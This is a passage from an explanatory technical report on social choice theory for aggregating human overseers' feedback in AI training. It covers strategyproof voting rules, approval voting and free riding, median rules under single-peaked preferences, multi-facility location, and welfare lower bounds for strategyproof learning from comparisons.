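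Giving each overseer one place to fill isn't truthful either. Suppose overseer 1 picks an output and overseer 2 then picks from what is left. Overseer 1 values A at 3, B at 2 and C at 0, and overseer 2 prefers A to C and C to B. If overseer 1 picks A, overseer 2 picks C, and the pair is worth 3 to overseer 1. If overseer 1 picks B instead, overseer 2 picks A, and the pair is worth 5 to overseer 1.

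Using a random rule helps only by giving more than one overseer a chance to be the dictator. Roy and Sadhukhan (2021), in *Formation of Committees under Constraints through Random Voting Rules*, show that under any nontrivial limit on the size of the set, the onto strategyproof random rules are random dictatorships over the allowed sets. A developer selecting 10,000 outputs with such a rule would have to let one randomly drawn overseer choose all of them.

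### Approving two when two will win

A natural rule for selecting two outputs is to have each overseer approve two and choose the two with the most approvals. Suppose nine overseers have voted, giving A, C and D five approvals each and B three. Ties between C and D go to D. The tenth overseer ranks the outputs A, B, C, D from best to worst.

| Output | Approvals from the nine | Total if the tenth approves A and B | Total if the tenth approves A and C |
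|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Selected | | A and D | A and C |

An overseer who votes honestly wastes an approval on B, which can't win. If they claim to like C more than B, C replaces D in the chosen set. The overseer prefers C to D, so with additive preferences they must also prefer {A, C} to {A, D}.

If overseers can approve as many outputs as they like, the tenth overseer no longer needs to tell this particular lie, because they can approve A, B and C. But, as in thumbs-up voting for a single winner, an overseer with a full ranking still has no ballot that is best however the others vote.

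### When overseers only count approved outputs

Approval voting becomes truthful if overseers sort the outputs into good and bad and don't care about differences within each group. They then want the chosen set to contain as many good outputs as possible. This may fairly describe overseers who check whether answers to math problems are correct, but it fits poorly for questions of style, where people usually like some acceptable answers more than others.

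Peters notes in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* that under this assumption nobody can gain by lying if overseers may approve any number of outputs, the k outputs with the most approvals win, and a fixed order settles ties. We can see why by breaking a lie into single changes to an honest ballot.

- If the overseer withdraws approval from a good output, either nothing changes or that output loses its place to another one. The number of good outputs in the set stays the same or falls.
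- If they approve a bad output, either nothing changes or it takes the place of another output. Again, the number of good outputs can't rise.

In the example above, suppose the tenth overseer thinks A and B are good, and C and D are equally bad. Both {A, D} and {A, C} contain one good output, so the overseer gains nothing from the lie. If they also think C is good, they can honestly approve A, B and C and get A and C.

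This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because they assume that overseers rank the possible sets without ties. An overseer who approves only A and B puts {A, B} first and {C, D} last but is indifferent among the other four pairs. It also makes no difference if overseers mind bad outputs as much as they value good ones, because with k fixed, each additional good output in the set replaces a bad one.

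### Proportional representation

Approval voting can ignore a large minority. In an example from Peters, a rule must choose three outputs, and five overseers approve A, B and C while four approve only D. Approval voting chooses A, B and C, which have five approvals each, so four of the nine overseers get no output they approved.

Proportional Approval Voting corrects this by giving a set less credit for each additional member that the same overseer approves. A set scores 1 for an overseer who approves one of its members, 1 + 1/2 for one who approves two, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 for one who approves three, and so on. The set with the highest total wins. In the example, {A, B, C} scores about 9.2 and {A, B, D} scores 11.5, so D gets a place.

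But overseers can gain under this rule by hiding what they like. Peters gives an example where the rule chooses three outputs. Three overseers approve A, B and C, and two approve A, B and D.

| | Score of {A, B, C} | Score of {A, B, D} |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 8.5 | 8.17 |
| One of the last two overseers reports only D | 7 | 7.33 |

The liar doesn't report approving A and B, relying on the others to get them selected. The liar then appears to have no approved outputs among those selected, so the rule adds D. The liar ends up with all three outputs they approve, rather than two. Researchers call this Hylland free riding.

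Peters proves that no cleverer formula can repair this. For k of at least 3, more than k outputs, and a number of overseers n that is divisible by k, no rule for approval ballots satisfies all of these conditions:

- Nobody can gain by leaving approved outputs off their ballot. A gain here means getting every approved output they would have gotten anyway, plus at least one more.
- If any two ballots are either identical or have nothing in common, and at least n/k overseers approve only output x, then x wins.
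- An output that nobody approves never wins when at least k outputs have some support.

These demands are weak. A rule doesn't have to deter anyone from adding false approvals, and it has to protect a minority only when that minority agrees completely on a single output that nobody else wants.

The smallest case has three overseers and a rule that selects three of four outputs. Suppose overseer 1 approves A and B, overseer 2 approves only C, and overseer 3 approves only D. The rule must select C and D, because each is the sole choice of a third of the panel. It therefore rejects either A or B, and we can label the rejected one B.

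Now suppose overseer 2 approves A as well as C. They must get both, since otherwise they would gain by leaving A off. D must still win, because the second condition would give D a place if overseers 1 and 2 both approved A, B and C. If approving fewer outputs could make D lose, one of them would gain by leaving outputs off. So the result is {A, C, D}, and overseer 1 gets A but not B.

Next, overseer 1 drops A and approves only B. B and D must now win, so the rule rejects A or C. It can't reject C, because overseer 1 could then get both A and B by hiding their approval of A. So it rejects A. The same reasoning works six more times.

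| Step | Overseer 1 approves | Overseer 2 approves | Overseer 3 approves | Rejected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B | C | D | B |
| 1 | B | A, C | D | A |
| 2 | B | A | C, D | C |
| 3 | B | A, D | C | D |
| 4 | B | D | A, C | A |
| 5 | B | C, D | A | C |
| 6 | B | C | A, D | D |
| 7 | A, B | C | D | A |

The ballots in the last row are the same as at the start, but the rejected output is different, so no such rule exists. Peters found the proof using software that checks whether logical conditions can all hold at once, then extended it by hand to larger panels and sets.

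This theorem applies to Conitzer and colleagues' suggestion to select three representative answers whenever the number of overseers is a multiple of three. For other panel sizes, it is less clear whether the conditions conflict. Peters's software found rules that meet them for some small panels, but these rules have no short description, and he thinks they may disappear as panels grow. He proves that the conditions conflict for every panel of at least k² overseers if they require that any group larger than n/(k + 1) that approves a single output gets it, regardless of the other ballots.

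Choosing only two outputs is easier when the number of overseers is odd, because ordinary approval voting is then truthful and gives large groups some representation. Any group of at least half the overseers is a majority. If its members all approve one output, the output with the most approvals must also have majority support. Two majorities always share a member, so at least one person in the group approves a winning output. With an even number of overseers and at least four outputs to choose from, Peters shows that truthfulness and representation conflict again under somewhat stronger conditions.

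### Overseers who coordinate

Approval voting is much easier to manipulate when overseers coordinate than when each lies alone, even if each overseer cares only about how many of the selected outputs they approve of. Suppose two outputs will be selected. Overseer 1 approves only A, overseer 2 approves only B, overseers 3 and 4 each approve both C and D, and overseer 5 approves both A and B. Every output has two approvals, so if ties favor C and D, those two win. If overseers 1 and 2 agree to report approving both A and B, those outputs win with three approvals each. Overseers 1 and 2 then each get one output they truly approve of instead of none.

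An overseer can also help a colleague without making the outcome worse for themselves. In the earlier example with ten overseers, the tenth is indifferent between {A, C} and {A, D} if they think only A and B are good. By approving C, they help anyone who likes C but not D.

Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues (2024), in *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting*, prove that when k is at most m − 2, no acceptable rule for choosing k of m outputs can prevent every group of overseers from misreporting in a way that benefits at least one member and harms none. Any rule that does prevent this sometimes fails to choose a set of k outputs even though every overseer approves exactly those k.

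The proof replaces each overseer who has a ranking with several overseers who have approval ballots. With k = 1, an overseer with the ranking ABC becomes one who approves only A and one who approves A and B. If the original overseer could lie to change the winner from C to B, the two new overseers could do the same together. The one who approves A and B would gain, and the other would be no worse off. For larger k, the proof adds k − 1 outputs that everybody approves. A rule that groups can't manipulate therefore yields a strategyproof rule for rankings, and by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem some overseer dictates that rule's outcome.

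That overseer's indifference causes the contradiction. Suppose the approval overseer who controls the choice between A and B likes both equally, while one colleague wants A and another wants B. Whichever output the rule selects, the controlling overseer can join the colleague who wanted the other one and switch the result.

Some rules meet the weaker requirement of resisting only schemes in which every member gains, but the known examples aren't attractive. One takes a single overseer's approved outputs and uses a fixed order to fill empty places or remove extra outputs. Caragiannis and colleagues also apply their theorem to classifiers that must label exactly k of m items positive, as when a school has a fixed number of places. In that setting, any rule that prevents favors can mislabel items on which everyone agrees.

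### Sets used whole and shortlists

How an overseer should judge a set depends on what the developer does with it. All k outputs matter if the model trains on all of them, but if the set is a shortlist from which the developer will draw one output, only that output matters.

The distinction makes no difference to incentives when every shortlist has the same size k and each output on it is equally likely to be drawn. A shortlist's expected value is then the total value of its outputs divided by k, so overseers rank shortlists as they would under additive preferences, and the same impossibility applies.

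The results can change if the number of outputs can vary or overseers don't know how the final choice will be made. An optimist judges a shortlist by its best output, and a pessimist by its worst. Ianovski and Wilson (2016) state the Duggan-Schwartz theorem in *Manipulability of Consular Election Rules*. It applies to rules that turn rankings of at least three outputs into a set of any size, and that can select each output on its own. If neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by lying under such a rule, there is an overseer whose favorite is always in the set.

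This is a much weaker conclusion than dictatorship, because it can be true of every overseer at once. For example, a rule can shortlist every output that some overseer ranks first. An optimist who reports truthfully always finds their favorite on the list. A pessimist can't remove the other overseers' favorites, and falsely naming a different favorite of their own can make the worst output on the list worse but never better.

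The same rule can give overseers a reason to misreport if the developer uses the whole set. Suppose two overseers both rank A first, and overseer 1 also thinks B would be good to have. Honest reports produce {A}. If overseer 1 names B instead, the result is {A, B}, which is better for overseer 1 if the developer trains the model on both outputs. If the developer drew one output at random, {A} would be better for overseer 1.

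Campbell and Kelly (2002), in *A leximin characterization of strategy-proof and non-resolute social choice procedures*, study overseers who compare sets by their worst members first. They find that a strategyproof rule can produce sets of every size from 1 to k by combining the favorites of k fixed overseers. But if every set must have more than one member, no strategyproof rule lets the size vary. A developer who wants sometimes two answers and sometimes three would therefore have no truthful rule for such overseers.

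The Duggan-Schwartz theorem assumes that every output can win alone, so it doesn't apply to a rule that must select exactly two. Ianovski and Wilson assume only that every output belongs to at least one possible pair. They prove that if neither optimists nor pessimists can gain by lying, some overseer always gets their favorite among the possible pairs, unless the rule consists of two separate choices. One such exception is a rule that picks one output from {A, B} and one from {C, D}, each by majority vote. With five or more outputs, one of the two groups has at least three members, so by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem one overseer decides that group's winner.

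They suspect that something similar holds for larger sets but find several obstacles to proving it. *Strategy-proof resolute social choice correspondences* shows that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite impossibility extends to sets of any fixed size if preferences over sets follow in a reasonable way from preferences over their members.

Ianovski and Wilson consider that last assumption the greatest weakness of their paper. Two overseers may both rank A first and B second, even though one thinks the two outputs go well together and the other would never want both. A rule that uses only rankings of single outputs has to treat these overseers alike.

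## Single-peaked preferences and median rules

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and the impossibility results for sets of outputs apply when overseers might hold a wide range of preferences, but on some questions the range is probably narrower. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely a model should answer questions about drug doses, on a scale from 0 (a flat refusal) to 10 (a full answer with no warnings). An overseer whose favorite level is 3 would presumably prefer 4 to 8. If everyone's preferences follow the scale in this way, the developer can choose the median of the overseers' favorite levels, and no overseer can gain by lying.

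The economist Duncan Black described such preferences in 1948. Hervé Moulin, also an economist, worked out in 1980 which truthful rules they allow.

### Preferences with one peak

Place the outputs on a line and call overseer i's favorite their peak, pᵢ. The overseer has single-peaked preferences if, of any two outputs on the same side of the peak, they prefer the closer one. In symbols,

x ≻ᵢ y whenever y < x ≤ pᵢ or pᵢ ≤ x < y.

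Single-peaked preferences allow an overseer to rank two outputs on opposite sides of their peak either way. Someone with a peak of 4 might prefer 8 to 3, or 3 to 8. Overseers can also have different peaks, as long as they agree on the order of the outputs along the scale.

Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) show in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that an overseer's ranking is single-peaked exactly when it never places an output below both one on its left and one on its right. With three outputs, this rules out the two rankings that put the middle one last. With m outputs, 2^(m−1) rankings are single-peaked. For example, the eleven whole-number levels from 0 to 10 have about 40 million possible rankings, of which 1,024 are single-peaked.

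### Why the median is truthful

Suppose five overseers have peaks at 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. If the developer uses the mean of their reports, honest reports give 5. The overseer at 7 can report 10 instead, which raises the mean to 5.6, closer to their peak. Others can then exaggerate in response, as in the model of Wu and colleagues.

The median of the five overseers' peaks is 4, and no overseer can move it toward their own peak by misreporting. An overseer whose peak is 2 or 3 can only raise it, to no more than 7, while one whose peak is 7 or 9 can only lower it, to no less than 3.

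The same holds for any odd number of overseers. Let M be the median when overseer i is honest, and suppose pᵢ is below M.

1. If i reports some other level no higher than M, the median is still M, because at least half the reports are still at or below M and at least half are still at or above it.
2. If i reports a level above M, the median either stays at M or rises.
3. Any change therefore takes the result further from pᵢ on the same side, which i likes less.

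If pᵢ is above M, the same argument works in reverse. If pᵢ equals M, overseer i already has their favorite. The proof uses only i's own preferences, so reporting honestly remains best for a single-peaked overseer even if the others lie or have preferences that aren't single-peaked.

A group can't misreport in a way that benefits every member either. If a group raises the median from M to a higher level, at least one member whose true peak is at or below M must have reported a level above M. The higher median leaves that member worse off. Approval voting for several outputs lacks this protection.

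The median level also wins every head-to-head majority vote when the number of overseers is odd. In the example, the overseers at 2, 3 and 4 prefer 4 to any higher level, and those at 4, 7 and 9 prefer it to any lower level. The drawback is that the median ignores how far away the other peaks are. If the two most permissive overseers wanted 10 instead of 7 and 9, the result would still be 4.

### Moulin's extra votes

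Moulin showed that a developer can get other truthful rules by adding fixed votes before taking the median. Researchers call the imaginary people who cast them phantom voters. As Elkind and colleagues state the theorem, suppose a rule treats all overseers alike and never selects an output when everyone prefers some other one. It is then truthful for single-peaked preferences exactly when there are fixed levels α₁, …, αₙ₋₁ such that

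f(P) = median(p₁, …, pₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁).

The total number of votes is 2n − 1, which is always odd, so the formula also works for an even number of overseers. With five overseers, the developer chooses four extra votes.

| Extra votes | Result for peaks 2, 3, 4, 7, 9 | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | Selects the lowest peak |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | 3 | Selects the second-lowest peak |
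| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 4 | Selects the ordinary median |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 9 | Selects the highest peak |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Selects 5 unless all the peaks are on one side of it |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | Approximates the mean |

The first four rows are quota rules. If j of the extra votes are at 10 and the rest are at 0, the result reaches a given level only if at least n − j overseers have peaks at that level or higher. In the second row, j is 1, so the model can be as permissive as level 6, for example, only if at least four of the five overseers have peaks at 6 or higher. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) notes that splitting the extra votes equally between the two ends gives the ordinary median.

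Evenly spaced extra votes give a minority more influence. If four overseers want 0 and one wants 10, the ordinary median is 0, but the rule in the last row gives 2, the same as the mean. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) prove in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* that this rule is the only truthful one that is proportional, meaning that each overseer moves the result an equal distance when all peaks are at the two ends.

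To see why no other rules qualify, suppose one overseer reports their true peak of 3 and the result is 5. If they report 0 instead, a truthful rule must still select 5.

- The result can't rise, because an overseer with a true peak of 0 would then gain by reporting 3.
- It can't fall to a level from 3 up to 5, because the overseer with a peak of 3 would gain by reporting 0.
- It can't fall below 3 either. Some overseers with a peak of 3 would prefer even that result to 5, and they would gain.

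This argument assumes that the rule uses only the overseers' peaks. Moulin assumed this too, and later researchers proved that it holds for every truthful onto rule for single-peaked preferences.

Everyone with a peak below the result can therefore report 0, and everyone with a peak above it can report 10, without changing the result. The result then depends only on how many report 10. With five overseers, the developer has to choose a result for each case in which one, two, three or four of them report 10 and the rest report 0. These four results are the four extra votes. If the result is an overseer's own peak, it lies between the results the rule would select if that overseer reported 0 and if they reported 10.

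Many rules remain. By a formula in Narayanan's *Single-peaked domains with designer uncertainty* (2021), five overseers and eleven levels allow 1,001 of them.

If the developer doesn't need to treat overseers alike, there are more. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) gives the general formula:

f(P) = min over all groups S of max(highest peak in S, β_S).

Here β_S is the level that results if everyone in S reports 0 and everyone else reports 10, and it never rises when S gains a member. For the empty group, the formula uses β alone, which is 10. Suppose a panel has a doctor and two colleagues. The developer sets β to 0 for any group with the doctor and at least one colleague, to 4 for the two colleagues without the doctor, and to 10 for anyone alone. If the colleagues want 1 and 2 and the doctor wants 8, the result is 4. If the doctor wants 3 instead, the result is 3. The colleagues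 can restrain the model to level 4 on their own, but they need the doctor's support to go lower.

### Overseers who dislike the middle

Suppose the options are a refusal (0), a partial answer (5) and a full answer (10), and one overseer ranks the full answer first, the refusal second and the partial answer last. This is a reasonable ranking for a question about drug doses, since a partial answer might lead someone to take the wrong amount. But it isn't single-peaked, because the partial answer lies between the other two options and ranks below both.

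An overseer who ranks 10 first, 0 second and 5 last can gain by misreporting when the other two overseers report 0 and 5. An honest report of 10 makes the median 5, the overseer's last choice, while a report of 0 makes the median 0, their second choice.

The lie is risky, though, because if the others report 0 and 10, it produces a refusal instead of the full answer an honest report would have produced. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) analyzes how much an overseer must know about the others to lie safely under median rules when preferences can take any form.

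The choice of extra votes also affects how easily an overseer can find such a lie. Arribillaga and Bonifacio apply their test for obvious lies to median rules. Under the ordinary median with three overseers, no single report can rule out any option, so the lie doesn't count as obvious. If the lowest report always wins, the lie does count as obvious, because reporting 0 guarantees a refusal, while an honest report of 10 leaves a partial answer possible.

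A developer can't fix this by assuming that overseers have single-caved preferences, which Elkind and colleagues describe. Each overseer then has a least favorite point and likes outputs more the further they are from it. Truthful rules for these preferences can select at most two outputs, the ones at the ends of the line, so they can't select a compromise. That may be acceptable if nobody wants a partial answer, because a majority vote between refusing and answering fully is truthful.

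### Who decides the order

A median rule requires the outputs to be put in an order, and that order can determine the winner. Suppose two overseers rank A first, two rank C first and one ranks B first. If the developer puts the outputs in the order A, B, C, the median is B. In the order B, A, C it is A, and in the order A, C, B it is C. The order is obvious for numerical quantities such as length. It is less obvious whether a vague answer is more cautious than a detailed one with a warning, and whoever decides this has a lot of power over the result.

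Using the wrong order can also give an overseer a reason to misreport. Suppose the overseers' preferences are single-peaked on the order A, B, C, but the developer uses the order B, A, C and selects A as the median. The overseer who ranks B first might prefer C to A. By reporting C as their favorite, they make C the median and avoid A, their last choice.

If the developer inferred the order from the ballots, a lie could change the order as well as the votes. Elkind and colleagues therefore treat the order as fixed in advance.

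Narayanan considers the case where all the overseers know the order but the developer doesn't. The proposed procedure asks each overseer for the order and their preferences. If all of them, or all but one, agree on the order, the procedure applies a median rule to it. Otherwise, the overseer who names the largest whole number gets their favorite output. Under this procedure, honesty about preferences is best for each overseer whatever the others prefer, but only once overseers have reported the order truthfully. Reporting the order truthfully is only a Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is best for each overseer if the others do it too.

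If the developer thinks every order is possible and there are more than three outputs, only the ordinary median works among rules that treat overseers alike and respect a unanimous favorite, and it works only when the number of overseers is odd. This is because the same rankings can be single-peaked on several orders, and a rule must then give the same result for all of them. The ordinary median does, because the output it selects wins every head-to-head majority vote, whichever order is true.

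This suggests skipping the order and selecting the output that wins every head-to-head vote. Elkind and colleagues prove that this is truthful as long as such an output always exists, even after a lie. But a lie can create a cycle. Suppose the true rankings are ABC, BCA and CBA, so B wins. If the third overseer reports CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the developer's fallback rule then selects C, the third overseer gets their favorite. A developer who knows the order is A, B, C can prevent this by rejecting the ballot CAB, since it ranks B below both of its neighbors.

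Narayanan finds many more workable rules by adding the assumption that at least one overseer prefers to tell the truth about the order whenever lying wouldn't get them a better result. Any median rule with at least one extra vote at each end then works, provided at least three orders are possible. But all these results require overseers to share one order and know that they do, which is plausible for a committee setting a budget but less so for strangers comparing two chatbot answers.

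### Whether judgments of outputs fit one line

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether people's rankings of model outputs are single-peaked. Stanford University's textbook presents median rules as a way around the impossibility theorems, but it covers practical cases only in a discussion question about how to test a preference dataset for single-peakedness.

When preferences are single-peaked, every overseer's last choice is at one of the two ends of the line. So if three overseers judge the same three outputs and each ranks a different one last, no order makes all their preferences single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that finds a suitable order for a full set of rankings, or shows that none exists.

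Real labels would often fail an exact test of single-peakedness because people make mistakes. A developer could instead ask many overseers to rank a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer to the same prompt, and count how many put the partial answer last. Random rankings would put it last a third of the time. A much smaller share would support the caution scale for that prompt, and a share above a third would suggest that overseers see partial answers as a failure. Ordinary RLHF data are poorly suited to this test, since each overseer compares only a few answers and often no one else judges the same ones.

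Evidence from elections only weakly supports the assumption that preferences are single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that majority cycles are rare in practice. Single-peaked preferences would explain this, but so would other patterns of preference. The assumption seems safest when the options are levels of one quantity, such as the length of an answer, and weakest when a developer has to arrange finished answers along a line.

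### Medians on several scales

Answers usually differ in more than one way. Suppose overseers choose how much detail an answer gives and how many warnings it carries, each from 0 to 10. Three overseers have peaks at (0, 0), (4, 10) and (10, 2), where the first number is the level of detail. The coordinate-wise median takes the median on each scale, which gives (4, 2).

This rule is truthful if each overseer's preferences are single-peaked in a stronger sense, meaning that they prefer one result to another whenever the first lies between the second and their peak on every scale. Misreporting either leaves the median on each scale unchanged or moves it away from the overseer's peak. So if a misreport changes the result, the honest result lies between the new one and their peak on every scale, and they prefer the honest result.

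Border and Jordan extended Moulin's theorem to several dimensions in 1983, for continuous scales and preferences that are separable across them. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti did the same for finite grids in 1993. In both settings, the truthful rules that always choose a unanimous favorite decide each scale separately, using a rule of Moulin's type. The median-based training method of Kleine Buening and colleagues applies a similar idea to reward weights learned from comparisons.

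The condition fails if overseers care how the scales fit together. Suppose an overseer's favorite is (8, 8), but they mainly want the warnings to match the detail, so they prefer (4, 4) to (4, 8). If the other two overseers report their peaks as (2, 2) and (4, 10), an honest report gives (4, 8), but the overseer can get (4, 4) by reporting (8, 4).

The result also depends on which scales the developer uses. Overseers could vote on the total of detail and warnings and on the difference between them, instead of on each separately. For the three peaks (0, 0), (4, 10) and (10, 2), the totals are 0, 14 and 12, and detail minus warnings is 0, −6 and 8. The medians are 12 and 0, which means 6 for detail and 6 for warnings, while voting on each separately gives 4 and 2. If overseers judge answers by straight-line distance from their peak, both versions are strategyproof, so that property is no reason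 to prefer either one.

With three or more scales, every overseer may prefer another point to the coordinate-wise median. Suppose three overseers have peaks at (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). The median is (0, 0, 0), at a straight-line distance of 10 from each peak, but the point (10/3, 10/3, 10/3) is only about 8.2 from each. The coordinate-wise median also does not always win head-to-head votes, because majority cycles can occur with two or more scales.

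A good fit in several dimensions may also be uninformative. Under one definition that Elkind and colleagues examine, any set of rankings of up to 4 outputs is single-peaked in two dimensions, and any set of rankings of up to 16 is single-peaked in three. A developer who places the outputs after seeing the rankings could therefore always find a fit for a small set of outputs.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes, instead of single-peaked preferences, that each overseer's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the model chooses between two answers for each query. Overseers vote on each query separately, which is truthful for the same reason as the earlier votes between two answers per prompt. This works with any number of features, but the developer has to know each overseer's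 weights, or at least which answer they favor. The features can still represent a favorite level p on some scale x, because the utility −(x − p)² is a weighted sum of x and x² plus a constant.

### Several points on one line

A developer might also offer answers at k levels of caution and let each person use the one they like best. An overseer then cares only about the offered level nearest their ideal. Economists and computer scientists study this as facility location, in which a town places k clinics along a road and everyone goes to the closest. They add up the distances from people to their nearest clinics and judge a rule by the ratio of that total to the smallest possible one. A rule with a ratio of 4 never produces a total more than four times the minimum.

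When only one level is chosen, the median minimizes the total distance to the overseers' peaks, so its approximation ratio is 1. For peaks of 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, the total distance is 11 from the median (4) and 12 from the mean (5).

With two levels, minimizing the total distance is no longer truthful. Suppose three overseers have peaks at 0, 4 and 10. The total distance is smallest when 0 and 4 share a level and 10 gets its own. Any shared level from 0 to 4 gives the same total, so suppose the developer picks the most cautious one and offers 0 and 10. The overseer at 4 is then 4 away from the nearest level. If they report 6 instead, the total reported distance is smallest when 6 and 10 share a level, and the developer offers 0 and 6. The nearest level is then only 2 away from the overseer's true peak.

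A developer can instead offer the peaks at two fixed ranks, such as the second- and fourth-lowest. *Design and Characterization of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms for Two-Facility Game on a Line* (2024) notes that this is truthful but that only the lowest and highest peaks give a bounded ratio. If four overseers want 0 and one wants 10, the second- and fourth-lowest peaks are both 0, so the total distance is 10, whereas offering 0 and 10 would make it zero.

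Offering the two extremes avoids this but can leave overseers in the middle far from both levels. If the peaks are 0, 5, 5, 5 and 10, the developer offers 0 and 10, and the total distance is 15. Offering 0 and 5 would reduce it to 5. With n overseers, the worst-case ratio of the total distance to the smallest possible total is n − 2. Fotakis and Tzamos (2012), in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games*, prove that no deterministic truthful rule has a lower worst-case ratio when there are at least five overseers. Any such rule with a bounded ratio either offers the two extremes or has one overseer whose peak is always offered. They also prove that for k ≥ 3 levels, no deterministic truthful rule that treats overseers alike has a bounded ratio, even with only k + 1 overseers.

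Randomizing helps much more here than it did for choosing one output. Lu, Sun, Wang and Zhu (2010) proposed a rule in which the developer draws one overseer at random, draws a second with probability proportional to the distance between their peak and the first overseer's, and offers both peaks. With peaks of 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, if the first draw is 4, the second is 9 with probability 5/11. The rule's ratio is 4 however many overseers there are. *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (2026) improves on this, and *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location* (Jia, 2026) reaches about 3.52 on a line by mixing two random rules. The best known lower bound is only 1.045, so better rules may exist.

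*Anchoring for Truthfulness* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gives the first known truthful rule for three levels with a ratio independent of the number of overseers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 discovered the rule, which has a ratio of 8, and proved it truthful. Jia's rule is simpler and has a ratio of 6. It draws three overseers with probability proportional to the product of the two gaps between their peaks. With four overseers with peaks at 0, 1, 4 and 7, it works as follows.

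| Levels offered | Product of gaps | Probability | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 7 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 0, 4, 7 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 7 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.3 | 1 |

The average total distance is 1.6, compared with a minimum of 1. The rule favors levels that are well spread out, so it seldom offers both 0 and 1.

Under these random rules, an overseer can't reduce their expected distance from the outcome by lying, but someone who minds one very bad result more than several slightly bad ones might still gain from it. Gibbard's standard for random rules was stricter because it covered every utility function that fits an overseer's ranking.

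Both three-level rules stop being truthful at four levels. A truthful random rule exists for any number of levels, but its guaranteed ratio grows with the number of overseers. Aziz and colleagues point out that a ratio of 4k is possible if the developer can make each overseer whose report is selected use the level they reported, even when another is closer to what they want. This discourages misreporting, because an overseer who lies may have to use the level they falsely reported. A developer could enforce this by giving each person one fixed version of the model, but not by showing several answers side by side, because people could then read whichever answer they like.

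## Truthful training from comparisons: a lower bound and a median method

Under a median rule, each overseer names a favorite level on a scale that everyone accepts. Overseers in RLHF have no such scale and instead choose between pairs of answers, somewhat inconsistently. Their choices are used to train a policy that has to answer every prompt. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in this setting a fully strategyproof method can lose almost all the available welfare. They propose a median-based method that limits how much an overseer can gain by lying.

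As in their manipulation examples, an overseer's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, of which there are now d. Write wᵢ for overseer i's list of weights and z(π) for the average level of each feature in the answers that policy π gives. The overseer's utility is

Jᵢ(π) = wᵢ · z(π),

which means multiplying each weight by the matching feature level and adding up the results. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a point z(π) from those the model can reach. An overseer with a positive weight on a feature always wants more of it, so nobody has a favorite level in the middle.

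### Turning a vote into a training problem

The lower bound comes from writing an ordinary vote as a training problem. Suppose one prompt has m possible answers, and each answer has its own feature, equal to 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. An overseer's weight on a feature is then their reward for the matching answer, so the weights can express any ranking. Kleine Buening and colleagues set the reward at 1 for an overseer's first choice, 1 − δ for the second and δ(m − j) for the answer in each later place j, where δ is a tiny positive number. Each overseer therefore values their top two answers almost equally and gets almost no reward from the rest.

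We assume for now that any strategyproof training method learns the reported weights exactly and always chooses a single answer. Combining such a method with the translation from rankings to weights gives a rule that selects an answer from the overseers' rankings. This rule is also strategyproof, because an overseer who gained by reporting a false ranking could gain in training by labeling according to the matching false weights. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, either the rule has a dictator or at most two answers can win.

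Suppose there are five overseers and the first is the dictator.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | 1 | 1 − δ |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.2 | Almost 1 |

The method selects A, which gives a fifth of the welfare that B would. With n overseers, the fraction is 1/n. A method that can only select A or B does even worse when all overseers rank C first and D second, because A and B are then worth almost nothing to anyone.

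So no strategyproof method of this kind can guarantee more than 1/n of the best possible welfare, which is 1 percent for a panel of 100. Collecting more labels doesn't help, since the argument already assumes that the developer knows the reported weights exactly. But the bound is a worst case over everything overseers might want, and Kleine Buening and colleagues added "in the worst case" to this claim in the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 version.

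Honest labels are noisy, so the trained policy is partly random even if the training procedure is deterministic. The bound therefore has to cover methods that select answers by lottery. To cover them, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a profile like the immigration example, where the overseers all have different first choices but the same second choice. That second choice gives everyone a reward of almost 1, but a random dictatorship never selects it.

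Their proof treats every rule that depends on one person as a dictatorship. Gibbard's theorem on random rules also allows other one-person rules, such as drawing an overseer and tossing a coin between that person's top two answers. This rule is truthful. In their profile it selects the shared answer half the time, which secures more than half of the best possible welfare. The proof can be repaired for rules that use only rankings. If each overseer ranks 100 private favorites above the shared answer, a truthful rule of this type that treats all answers alike selects the shared answer with probability at most 1/101, because it can't give an answer a higher probability than those ranked above it. Rules that favor particular answers fail when the shared answer is one they don't favor.

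If nobody's utility can be negative, a uniform random dictatorship guarantees at least 1/n of the best possible welfare, because each overseer has a 1/n chance of getting their favorite policy. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure utility relative to a model that picks between two answers at random, so utilities can be negative. They prove that a random dictatorship can then fall below any positive fraction of the best possible welfare. Suppose nine overseers get 0.1 from answer A and −0.1 from B, while a tenth gets −2 from A and 2 from B. Average utility is −0.11 under A and 0.11 under B. The random dictatorship selects A nine times in ten, so the expected average is about −0.09, compared with 0 for a coin toss.

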